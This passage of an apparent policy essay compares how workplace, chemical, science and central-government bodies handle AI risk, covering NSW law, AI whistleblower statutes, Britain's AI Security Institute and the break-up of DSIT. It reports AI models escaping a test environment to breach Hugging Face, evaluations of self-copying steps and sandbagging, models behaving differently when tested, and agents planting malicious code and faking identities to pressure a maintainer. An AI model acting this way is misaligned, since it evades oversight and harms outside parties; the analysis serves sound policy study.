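Most American employers with more than ten staff keep a log of work injuries and illnesses, though federal rules exempt software publishers and other industries where few people get hurt. The log leaves out near misses. Britain and Australia require employers to report some near misses, such as the collapse of a crane that hits nobody. Inspectors in both countries can order dangerous work to stop at once, whereas federal inspectors in the United States generally have to ask a court to order it.

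### AI as a manager

Workplace regulators mostly deal with AI that gives workers orders, watches them or works beside them. In February 2026 New South Wales became the first Australian state to specifically regulate the risks of such AI, according to Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*. Its law covers any "digital work system", defined as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform. A business must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of such a system doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk.

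The law adds a separate duty for systems that allocate work, such as software that assigns deliveries to drivers. The NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), in the version that went to the upper house, lists four risks that a business has to consider:

- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for tracking performance
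- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination

Most of the law had not taken effect by mid-2026. Only the parts needed to write guidelines started when the law received assent, according to *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, a page by the state's workplace regulator, SafeWork NSW. The rest can't start until at least a month after SafeWork NSW publishes those guidelines. In June 2026 the agency was still developing them and had yet to hold a four-to-six-week public consultation, according to its *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*.

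The guidelines cover the most disputed part of the law, which lets union officials with an entry permit require a business to help them inspect a digital system when they suspect a breach. The officials must give at least 48 hours' notice. Business NSW's *Heavy‑handed AI rules set to slug NSW business* (2026) objected that this would open highly sensitive systems, including AI tools and company emails, to unions. SafeWork NSW replies that permit holders could already inspect any system relevant to a suspected breach, and that only the right to assistance is new. That right could matter a great deal, because an official who can see a scheduling system may still not know why it gave one driver twelve-hour shifts.

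The state is also paying more attention to mental strain. In October SafeWork NSW began its largest operation on psychological safety at work, according to *SafeWork NSW launches largest workplace psychological safety operation* (Hawkesbury Gazette, 2026). This is some evidence against Biber's prediction that agencies neglect harms they can't easily measure, although lawmakers had pushed the regulator to act. *Mental health reforms shift risk for NSW businesses* (Cueto, 2026) reports that lawmakers strengthened enforcement on mental health hazards while narrowing access to workers' compensation. Fewer claims may therefore succeed, so the problem could look smaller in the compensation figures even if just as many people became ill.

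The European Union has stricter rules for a narrower group. Its 2024 Platform Work Directive, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to put into national law, applies to companies that organise work through an app, such as delivery and ride-hailing firms. They must assess how their automated systems affect workers' physical and mental health, and may not use those systems to put undue pressure on workers. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, looked more broadly at AI and digital tools at work in a 2025 report. It described robots taking over dangerous jobs, but also new risks of injury from working beside them and of stress from constant monitoring.

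The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for robots, so inspectors rely on employers' general duty to protect workers and on older rules about guarding machinery. That duty covers only hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm, so it is poorly suited to addressing workplace surveillance.

These rules leave out a lot of what people fear from AI at work. Losing a job to a machine isn't a safety incident, nor is an AI system giving a customer bad advice. The New South Wales definition is broad enough to include a frontier model in a Sydney laboratory, but the new duties cover only the model's effects on workers.

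### One chemical plant, two regulators

Chemical accidents can harm both workers and people who live nearby. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, most of them outside the plant. In 1989 an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers. Congress addressed both dangers in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. It told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, to protect workers from chemical accidents, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to protect the public and the environment.

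OSHA issued its rule, called process safety management, in 1992. The EPA's rule, on risk management programs, followed in 1996.

| | OSHA: process safety management | EPA: risk management programs |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Workers at the plant | People and the environment outside |
| Hazard study | What could go wrong in the process, reviewed every five years | How far a worst-case release could spread, and how many people live within that distance; riskier plants also study the process |
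| Changes to the plant | Check the safety effects before making a change | Much the same for riskier plants |
| Incidents | Start investigating within 48 hours if an event caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release | Much the same for riskier plants, plus a five-year history of serious accidents |
| Paperwork | Stays at the plant for inspectors to see | The plant files a plan with the EPA and updates it at least every five years |

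There is less duplication than there appears to be, because the EPA largely copied OSHA's prevention rules for the riskiest processes. One well-run safety programme can therefore satisfy both agencies. This works because workers and neighbours need mostly the same protection. A sound valve, for example, keeps gas away from both the operator beside the tank and the school down the road.

The EPA's rule also requires plants to estimate how many neighbours a worst-case release could endanger. OSHA had little reason to ask for this, and its rule includes an emergency plan for the plant but no such estimate. Under the EPA's rule, engineers assume that the largest container fails, calculate how far the gas would travel at a dangerous concentration, and count the people within that distance. Local fire services can then plan for an evacuation.

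Having two agencies also leaves gaps, because each has its own list of chemicals and quantities. OSHA's rule starts at 1,500 pounds of chlorine and the EPA's at 2,500, so a plant with 2,000 pounds has to comply only with OSHA's. In 2013 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killing 15 people, most of them emergency responders. Both agencies had the mandate, but neither had listed ammonium nitrate in its rule. The depot had filed a plan with the EPA, but for ammonia, a different chemical. This supports the sceptics who think wording matters more than placement.

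### The same split at an AI laboratory

Several of OSHA's requirements would be useful in an AI laboratory, such as the check before any change. Before the July breach, OpenAI had switched off its models' usual filters but left the test environment with one outside link. A chemical engineer who wanted to disable a safety device and leave one pipe connected would first have to show what could go wrong. The 48-hour rule would also help because it covers near misses, which the reporting rules in California's SB 53 mostly leave out.

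But a workplace regulator would have little reason to write such rules for AI. OSHA's chemical rule protects the public largely because workers are standing next to the hazard. OpenAI's engineers were in no physical danger when its models broke into another company. If Congress made OSHA responsible for AI accidents inside the laboratory and another agency responsible for those outside, OSHA might conclude that it had almost nothing to do, even though people can best prevent an escape from inside the laboratory.

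Engineers can draw a circle around a plant to mark the area at risk from a gas leak, because gas thins out as it spreads. The outside agency could not rely on distance in this way for AI, because a copy of an agent on a server in another country can be just as capable as the original. A worst-case study for AI would have to be based on access instead. It could cover which networks and passwords an escaped agent could use, what it could reach within a day, and who would need a warning. Such a study would be much less certain than a gas calculation, but it might have led someone to notice the link that OpenAI's models used.

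The chemical example therefore supports giving the agency responsible for harm outside the building authority over precautions inside it, as the EPA has. It gives much less support to having one agency regulate AI risk inside the laboratory and another regulate it outside.

### Protection for people who speak up

AI risk also falls under labour law, through protections for employees who report dangers. Workplace safety statutes have long prohibited employers from punishing staff who complain about unsafe conditions. But an AI engineer is more likely to worry about danger to people outside the company, and that danger may not involve breaking any law.

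In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the case to argue that the law should address the particular ways AI companies keep staff quiet. It adds that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, with New York as an exception.

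California's SB 53 went further in 2025 by protecting some employees of frontier developers who warn of a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. This protection applies only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Any employee of a frontier developer can report a violation of the act, such as a misleading safety statement, an unreported critical safety incident or a failure to follow the developer's own published framework.

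LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it is unclear whether this definition covers much of the workforce or only part of the safety team. A court may have to decide. Contractors and outside evaluators aren't covered, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. They may be the first to see a problem, and a developer can end their contracts.

To be protected, an employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, whereas New York protects reports of danger to even one person. Engineers can rarely estimate how many people an untested model might hurt, so a cautious engineer may not report a danger at all.

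Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report dangers anonymously. They must update the person who made the report every month and the board every quarter. The channel may be the most useful part of the scheme, because the company can act without waiting for a regulator to understand the problem. But this only helps if the company is willing to act. If it punishes the employee instead, the state can fine it at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. The employee can also sue for damages, which is probably a stronger deterrent.

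### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, would cover far more people and set a lower threshold.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law since January 2026 | Bill |
| Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Covered employees | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
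| How serious it must be | A danger resulting from a catastrophic risk | A "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security |
| Who can receive the report | The attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with authority to act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company with authority to act |
| Remedies | Damages, court orders, and fines of up to $10,000 | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |

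Neither protects an employee who goes to a newspaper. But the federal bill would prevent companies from using contracts to take away its protections, including contracts that send disputes to private arbitration.

Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest proposal so far, and point out that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for decades without requiring a catastrophe. But the bill's wording is a little narrower than this suggests, because it protects reports of a *failure to respond appropriately* to such a danger. A company could argue that the first engineer to notice a problem had no failure to report. The bill also protects reports of security lapses that could let "a person" acquire advanced AI, but a lapse that let a model copy itself out of the laboratory would not clearly qualify. An engineer who reported one would have to rely on the public-danger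 provision. A court might read both provisions broadly, but Congress could easily fix the wording first.

Congress has treated the bill as labour law. The Senate version went to the committee responsible for health, education, labour and pensions. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, still listed it there in July 2026. The House version went to the Education and Workforce Committee. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried a faster route by offering nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But in September POGO (2026), a group that monitors the federal government, reported that the Senate had failed, by 50 votes to 46, to bring its defence bill to the floor. The Senate might therefore negotiate with the House using only its committee's version of the defence bill, and the negotiators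 would have to add the whistleblower text. If they don't, the whistleblower bill will lapse with the current Congress unless it passes separately.

Other bills would put similar protection elsewhere. The Great American AI Act, a draft that two House members released in June, includes it among wider rules for frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. In October three House members proposed protecting people who report wrongdoing at any company under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Jan Schakowsky's office's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026)). An engineer might care little which of these passed, as long as it covered the danger they wanted to report.

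The choice of category affects who handles a complaint about retaliation. Under Grassley's bill, an employee would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to court if the Secretary hadn't issued a final decision within 180 days. The procedure comes from aviation law, where OSHA investigates such complaints on the Secretary's behalf. OSHA could therefore get a role in AI safety, but its investigators would decide only whether a company had punished someone for speaking up, not whether the model was safe, and they couldn't stop the company using it.

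Somebody else has to act on the warning. In California, a covered employee can take it to the attorney general, but LawAI doubts that the attorney general has a clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. Cal OES, which receives the incident reports, isn't a listed recipient for warnings of catastrophic risk unless the employee is also reporting a violation. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

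### A failure that harms nobody on site

The July breach is a good test of workplace safety rules because it began in OpenAI's test environment and did its damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had no injury to record, even if the rules required it to keep a log. Its general duty under American workplace safety law didn't apply, because the escape was unlikely to kill or seriously injure its employees. The breach presumably put Hugging Face's staff under stress, but OpenAI's duty didn't cover them because it doesn't employ them.

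British law is broader. Since 1974 it has also required employers to protect people who don't work for them from risks created by their business. In 2007 a jury convicted London's Metropolitan Police of breaching this duty after officers shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, whom they had mistaken for a suicide bomber. Australian law imposes a similar duty. A workplace regulator in either country might be able to prosecute a developer whose escaped agent shut down a hospital's equipment and endangered patients. But the duty covers only health and safety, so it wouldn't apply to stolen data or a break-in at a software company.

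Protection for staff who report dangers could work earlier than any of this. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had noticed the test environment's outside link a week before the breach and told the attorney general. SB 53 would have protected the engineer if they were a covered employee and had reasonable cause to believe that the link created a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. If the company's published framework promised stricter isolation, any employee could instead have reported the broken promise. The federal bill would require only a reasonable belief that the company had failed to address a substantial and specific danger. Even then, a link that might let a model reach the internet could seem too minor to qualify until the model had used it.

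## Science and industry ministries

An engineer who reported the open link in OpenAI's test environment would have needed to reach someone who could judge what a model might do with it. Governments have mostly hired people with that expertise through their science and industry ministries, which treat AI as a technology to measure and promote.

Science and industry ministries focus less on injuries than on an AI system's capability, such as the share of hacking tasks it completes, and its reliability, meaning how consistently it does what people intended. A new model or a surprising test result is enough for them to start work, so they can study loss of control before it harms anyone. But a test score doesn't oblige anyone to act, and the tools these ministries usually use are binding on almost no one.

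| Tool | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Researchers set a model tasks and score the results | Covers only models they can get and behaviour they think to test |
| Research grant | The ministry pays outside scientists to work on a problem | Developers can ignore the results |
| Standard | Experts agree on a way to test systems or manage risks | Voluntary unless a law refers to it |
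| Voluntary agreement | A developer promises access or information | The developer can withdraw |

### What Britain's institute measured

Britain's AI Security Institute belonged to the science department, DSIT, from 2023 until July 2026. By the end of March 2026 it had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT (2026). The institute had £66 million a year and priority use of public supercomputers, according to its website.

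The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of results, including tests of whether models could copy themselves. To do this in the real world, a model would have to obtain its own weights and computing power, install a copy and keep it running. The researchers turned these steps into 20 evaluations, with tasks such as passing a financial company's identity checks or buying time on a cloud server. On 11 of the evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

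That doesn't mean a model had a 60% chance of escaping. The tasks were simplified, and the models did worse at installing copies and keeping access than at getting money and computing power. A real escape would also require every step to succeed in order, without anyone noticing. If four independent steps each had a 60% chance, all four would succeed about 13% of the time, though an agent might be able to try more than once.

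The institute also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. Models could do this when researchers told them to. An automated monitor then searched more than 2,700 records of earlier tests and found no unprompted reasoning about underperforming. A few models did recognize that they were being tested and behaved differently.

This is only mildly reassuring, because the detection methods have weaknesses. One reads a model's answers and written reasoning, and another looks for signs of deception in its internal activity. The second worked well on small models, but both were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task. The institute concedes that its monitor could have missed sandbagging.

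Other staff worked on containing models that might be uncooperative. The House of Lords Library describes procedures in which AI monitors flag suspicious behaviour and people then check it. These procedures are closer to engineering than to regulation, and a developer could adopt them without waiting for a law.

In August 2026, soon after the institute left DSIT, agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project during the institute's routine tests. They also created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). The institute disclosed this about a week after the tests. A government that tests dangerous behaviour needs the same containment and reporting rules it might want developers to follow.

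### Access by invitation

DSIT had agreements with the main frontier developers that let the institute test many models before release, but it had no legal power to demand this access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs, points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. If a model did badly, the institute could do little more than try to persuade its developer to fix or delay it.

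The weakness became obvious in September 2026, when the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. An official explained that "they're American companies" (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. The administration later reversed its decision (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The interruption lasted 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

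By then the institute was in the Cabinet Office, so being at the centre of government hadn't protected its access. The science department would probably have done no better, because the companies' own government had asked them to stop, and they had no dispute with Britain.

Voluntary access may also affect what the institute publishes, because developers will usually find it easier to cooperate with a tester that doesn't name them in its results. In one pair of tests for the trends report, the institute's experts took 10 minutes to get round one system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another system released six months later. The report doesn't name either system, so a hospital choosing between them couldn't use the result. The institute says it wanted to show trends rather than compare developers, which is a fair aim, and it has named models elsewhere,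 including in joint tests with its American counterpart in 2024.

### South Korea's legal duties

South Korea's science ministry has powers over AI developers that DSIT never had. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates "high-impact" systems, which are defined by their use and include those for healthcare and nuclear safety. It also regulates "high-performance" systems, whose training took at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

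Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, developers of high-performance systems may have to manage risks throughout a system's life, protect its users and report the results to the ministry, according to Cooley (2026). The act also applies to foreign systems that affect South Korean users or markets. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, which gives its developer two sets of duties.

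*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) describes South Korea as the first country with formal safety requirements for frontier AI. This is true only because the EU isn't a country; its duties for the largest models had applied since August 2025. Unlike the EU's code, South Korea's act doesn't name loss of control as a risk that developers must assess.

The highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, according to AlgeriaTech, a technology news site. Grounds for a fine include refusing an inspection and ignoring an order to correct a problem. A developer that managed its risks badly would therefore normally get an order first, and pay a fine only if it disobeyed. Such a fine is too small to matter to a frontier developer. The ministry's power to order a company to suspend a service is a much more serious threat.

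The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally put off both investigations and fines, according to the US International Trade Administration. It makes exceptions for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations, so it probably wouldn't investigate an agent that escaped but hurt nobody. Although the ministry's duties are based on how powerful a system is, in 2026 it investigates mainly when someone has been harmed.

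### Japan's law without fines

Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 requires less of companies. They must cooperate with government AI policy, but the act sets no fines for those that don't. If improper development or use of AI infringes people's rights, the government can investigate and then give guidance or advice. It can still punish companies under older laws, such as privacy or copyright law.

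Japan's prime minister chairs the headquarters that sets AI strategy, but the technical work is closer to the industry ministry. The country's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry oversees. The institute has no power to require developers to hand over a model.

The Japanese institute's 2024 guide to evaluating AI safety has ten headings, including toxic output, privacy, fairness and robustness. No heading is devoted to loss of control, though a tester could fit some of it under unintended use or robustness. A company could follow the guide carefully and never check whether its model can copy itself. The guide suits the chatbots and business tools that most Japanese companies build, but it would be a poor fit for a company training a frontier model.

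### The conflict of interest

Critics argue that a ministry responsible for growth will go easy on the industry it promotes. Biber argues that agencies tend to favour the goals that are easiest to measure, so a ministry could go easy on industry even if its officials aren't corrupt.

DSIT's own documents support the argument. Its stated purpose began with "driving economic growth" (DSIT, 2025), and growth was still its first priority the following year. Its 2025–26 report had six indicators for growth and one for trustworthy technology, the percentage of adults who had encountered something harmful online. None of these indicators would have shown whether the institute had found a dangerous model.

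The same report lists ten principal risks, including the sudden closure of a research university, but none concerns advanced AI. This omission is weaker evidence than it seems, because the list mainly covered risks to the department's own plans and the department kept a separate register for AI risks. The choice of indicators is better evidence, because it fits Biber's theory.

Reluctance to regulate AI seems to have been a policy of the whole British government, although a growth ministry had good reason to delay legislation. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and in January 2025 the government said it intended to put the institute on a statutory footing. By November 2026 MPs could still find no law giving the institute access to models. Four months after AI strategy left the department, the Prime Minister's Office was still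 asking companies to be transparent rather than requiring it.

South Korea is more open about its priorities. Its AI law aims both to promote the industry and to prevent harm, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The science ministry has said that it would rather boost growth than punish companies, according to Chambers' legal guide *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026). Ynet's *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the government hopes to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers, while start-ups complain that the law is vague. A grace period is a reasonable answer to a vague new law, and the EU has also postponed its high-risk rules. If the ministry kept extending the period after companies had had time to prepare, that would be better evidence of favouritism.

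Individuals can also have conflicts of interest. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected to Matt Clifford taking a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information. ARIA doesn't regulate AI, so the risk was more to the fairness of its funding than to safety rules.

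### The Atomic Energy Commission

The best-known example of this conflict is the US Atomic Energy Commission. From 1954 it had both to encourage companies to build nuclear power stations and to decide whether those stations were safe enough. It had outstanding scientists, many of them in its own national laboratories.

In the mid-1960s the commission updated a 1957 study of what a severe reactor accident could do. The original study had estimated up to 3,400 deaths, and early results for a larger reactor suggested as many as 45,000. The commission didn't publish the update, and the papers were not released until 1973. It also let the division that developed reactors control much of the safety research, and that division moved money towards a new type of reactor it wanted to build.

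In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission held hearings on emergency cooling systems. Researchers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the systems would work as promised, and the hearings revealed that managers had played down such doubts. The commission then tightened its rules, including the temperature limit that American reactor designers still use. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, moving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to another agency.

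This is strong evidence that an agency promoting a technology can withhold its own experts' findings, but much weaker evidence that separating promotion from regulation solves the problem. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the new regulator still had some of the old promotional attitudes. The regulator had inherited its predecessor's staff and rules. The two bodies also shared responsibility for the reactor, since the predecessor had approved its construction and the new regulator had licensed it to operate.

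Energy policy was another reason for splitting the Atomic Energy Commission. After the 1973 oil embargo, the White House and Congress wanted an agency that would develop every source of energy, but the commission was devoted to nuclear power. Concern about safety helped end the commission, but the commission might have survived longer without the energy crisis.

### The Minerals Management Service

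The US Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the income, and inspected the rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting a spill that lasted 87 days. Over the next 18 months, the government broke up the service and gave leasing, revenue collection and safety to three separate bodies.

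The income came to billions of dollars a year, which gave the service a reason to keep the industry drilling. Some inspectors in its Louisiana office had accepted gifts from companies, and one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company. The service had been considering since 1991 whether to make formal safety management systems compulsory, but left them voluntary until after the spill.

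But the service was also short of staff and expertise. It had about 60 inspectors for several thousand structures in the Gulf, and its rules had not kept up as companies drilled in deeper water. A service with no interest in revenue might have missed the same problems. Later results can't show whether separating the safety inspectors from the leasing staff helped, because Congress gave the inspectors more money at about the same time.

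The comparison with AI is weaker here than for nuclear power. DSIT didn't collect a share of AI companies' revenue, and it had no safety rules to relax. Its conflict would have shown up in which tests it paid for, what it let the institute publish, and what powers it asked Parliament for. The long wait over safety management systems may be the part most relevant to AI, since governments are again relying on voluntary measures while the technology becomes more dangerous.

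### Expertise and cooperation

Supporters of science ministries reply that only a technical ministry can hire the people and get the access needed to study loss of control. An emergency office or a consumer regulator would struggle to attract someone who had trained frontier models. The institute's technology chief came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than private companies.

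A ministry's role in promoting industry can also help it gain companies' cooperation. In July 2025 DSIT signed a voluntary memorandum with OpenAI that covered possible investment in British infrastructure, the use of AI in public services, and closer sharing of technical information with the institute. A regulator that could only threaten fines would have had less to offer, but the agreement also gave the department a reason not to upset OpenAI.

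The reply is right that technical staff are valuable, but "only" goes too far. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs nuclear engineers without promoting nuclear power. The AI Security Institute took its staff with it to the Cabinet Office, and it had advertised its support from the prime minister's office while it was still in DSIT. Good researchers seem to want interesting work, computers and influence, which several parts of a government can provide.

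The institute's publications count against the simplest version of the conflict argument. While it was part of a growth department, it told the public that models were rapidly getting better at the steps needed to copy themselves, and that it had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, hid its most alarming estimates for about eight years. However, the trends report named no developer and delayed no product. A result that named a developer and threatened a launch or an investment would have tested the department's honesty more, and there is no public record of DSIT facing one. Outsiders also might not know if DSIT had suppressed something, given how long the commission's estimates stayed hidden.

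Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to go further into industrial policy by helping British companies that test and certify AI systems win contracts. These companies would at least profit from more testing, but many of their customers would be the developers whose models they judged. The institute would also have a new industry to protect.

The MPs want the government to create a legal right to test models, which would leave a ministry with less need to offer companies something in return for cooperation. The right would help most with companies based in Britain, but most frontier developers are in the United States and China. If the US government told an American company to withhold a model, Britain could do little more than threaten to keep the model off the British market.

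## The prime minister's office and shared responsibility

Britain would need its ministries for trade, foreign affairs and technology to agree before it could keep an American model off the British market, and no ministry can overrule another. The prime minister can usually settle disagreements between them, which is the simplest reason for running AI policy from the centre of government. In Britain, that means the prime minister's staff in Downing Street and the Cabinet Office.

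The centre can take up anything the prime minister considers urgent, rather than a fixed list of harms. It usually acts because of a crisis or a political promise. Its instructions bind ministries but not companies. It mainly works by calling ministers together, settling their disputes and advising the Treasury on which of their plans to fund.

### For and against the centre

Authority matters most when a risk crosses departmental boundaries, as Hallett found in the Covid-19 inquiry. If an AI agent were spreading through rented servers, the health, energy and transport ministries might all want the same engineers, and somebody would have to decide which ministry got them. In the most serious emergencies, ministers and officials already make such choices together in the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms (COBR). AI specialists who worked nearby could join them quickly. Parliament would also have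 one minister to question, who couldn't blame another department.

The Cabinet Office has less authority than its position suggests. It can bring departments together to prepare for a risk, but the National Audit Office points out that it isn't responsible for making them comply. The prime minister can insist, but is often busy with other matters. A central unit may also be short-lived. Japan's AI headquarters is under the prime minister by law, whereas a British prime minister can move a unit into or out of the Cabinet Office with a written statement.

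Supporters of spreading the work argue that an official who has dealt with electricity companies for years knows, unlike an AI specialist in Downing Street, which failures those companies can cope with. A single AI office is also a single point of failure. When the White House temporarily kept new American models from the AI Security Institute in September, every British ministry that relied on the institute's tests was affected. A company that wanted lenient treatment would also have to win over only one office. Prime ministers want economic growth as much as science ministers do, so moving AI to the prime minister's office doesn't remove that danger.

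### How Burnham divided the science department

Rishi Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2023. The next year Keir Starmer's government added the Government Digital Service, which builds online public services and had been in the Cabinet Office. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and abolished DSIT almost immediately. The UK Government and ministers in the House of Lords described where its work would go:

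- The Cabinet Office took AI strategy, the AI Security Institute and the task of getting the civil service to use AI.
- The business department took science, research funding and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. It became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.
- The culture department took the Government Digital Service, telecoms and online safety, and became the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

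Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve him most directly. Antonia Romeo, the head of the civil service, leads it (Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*). The office includes a new AI Taskforce under Patrick Vallance, a former DSIT minister. The AI Security Institute's position is less clear. The government's fact sheet puts it in the Cabinet Office, but a minister told the Lords that it would be part of the new prime minister's office (Computer Weekly, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*).

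Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister in DSIT, became AI minister with the right to attend cabinet. He works for both the Cabinet Office and the business department. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) notes that he isn't a full cabinet member. The promotion is a smaller gain for AI than it sounds, because Burnham also abolished the post of technology secretary, whose holder had been a full member. ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* covers both changes. Louise Haigh, the full cabinet member who now heads the Cabinet Office, also runs the prime minister's new base in Manchester.

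The government mostly gave economic reasons for the change. It wants the taskforce to use AI for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation", and it presented the institute's move as part of a plan to spread AI through the civil service. Its fact sheet doesn't mention loss of control. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department* reports that the idea of abolishing DSIT came from inside the Cabinet Office. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, told the newspaper that Cabinet Office officials had resented losing responsibility for digital government in 2024. He is not a neutral source, but if he is right, the institute moved partly because of an unrelated quarrel. That would make the move a better test than most of what placement changes, because nobody would have chosen the institute's new home with dangerous models in mind.

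### Criticism and defence

The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Britain is run, opposed the break-up. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop argues that DSIT was one of the few new departments with a clear logic, and that Burnham dismantled it just as it was starting to work well. A reorganisation can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including new computer systems, pay adjustments and lost working time. DSIT could also consider AI together with other technologies and the government's digital plans. Two departments now support the AI minister, and neither contains the Government Digital Service or its AI incubator. If Burnham thought DSIT was weak, she writes, he should have given it more support.

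Ministers replied that science and technology shouldn't be "an isolated issue". Ruth Anderson, who answered for the government in the Lords, promised a more coherent and agile structure. She argued that technology was moving so fast that a dedicated minister needed to attend cabinet. The Institute for Government partly agreed. In 2024 its commission had recommended a stronger prime minister's office, and its chief executive, Hannah White, called the new office "long overdue".

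The defence gives a reason to put AI strategy near the prime minister, but none for Burnham's transfer of digital government to the culture department. That transfer may be the worst part of the change for handling an emergency, because it separates people who would need to work together. Suppose an AI agent got into a public benefits website and was running on a telecoms company's servers. Before July, the people who understood the model, the website and the telecoms company all worked for DSIT. Now the people who understand the model work for the Cabinet Office, and the others work for the culture department.

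Other critics worried about delay. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the Lords, expected the reorganisation to take 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models. Two weeks after the announcement, the government had not told Parliament which ministers would do what or where DSIT's staff would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026). *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (Trendall, 2026) reports that MPs found an earlier reorganisation, the 2024 move of the Government Digital Service, had delayed the service's work and "hamstrung" the government's digital plans. The same MPs thought the service should have stayed in the Cabinet Office, so they objected to where it went as well as to the disruption.

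The AI Security Institute seems to have avoided the worst of this disruption. It was running routine tests in August, and the US government caused its longest known interruption. A research team that keeps its staff and computers when it moves can continue much as before, but officials who depend on colleagues in other teams have to rebuild those relationships.

### Before and after July

By early December the institute and the ministers above it had new work and more money, but no new powers.

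| | Before the reorganisation | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | Research and testing | The same, plus a part in a programme for responding to incidents with AI agents |
| Budget | £66 million a year for the institute | An extra £500 million in the Budget, shared with cyber defence and the protection of public services |
| Powers | None to demand a model or delay its release | The same |
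| Outputs | Tests of more than 30 models and a public report on trends | Further tests and a published warning to the prime minister |

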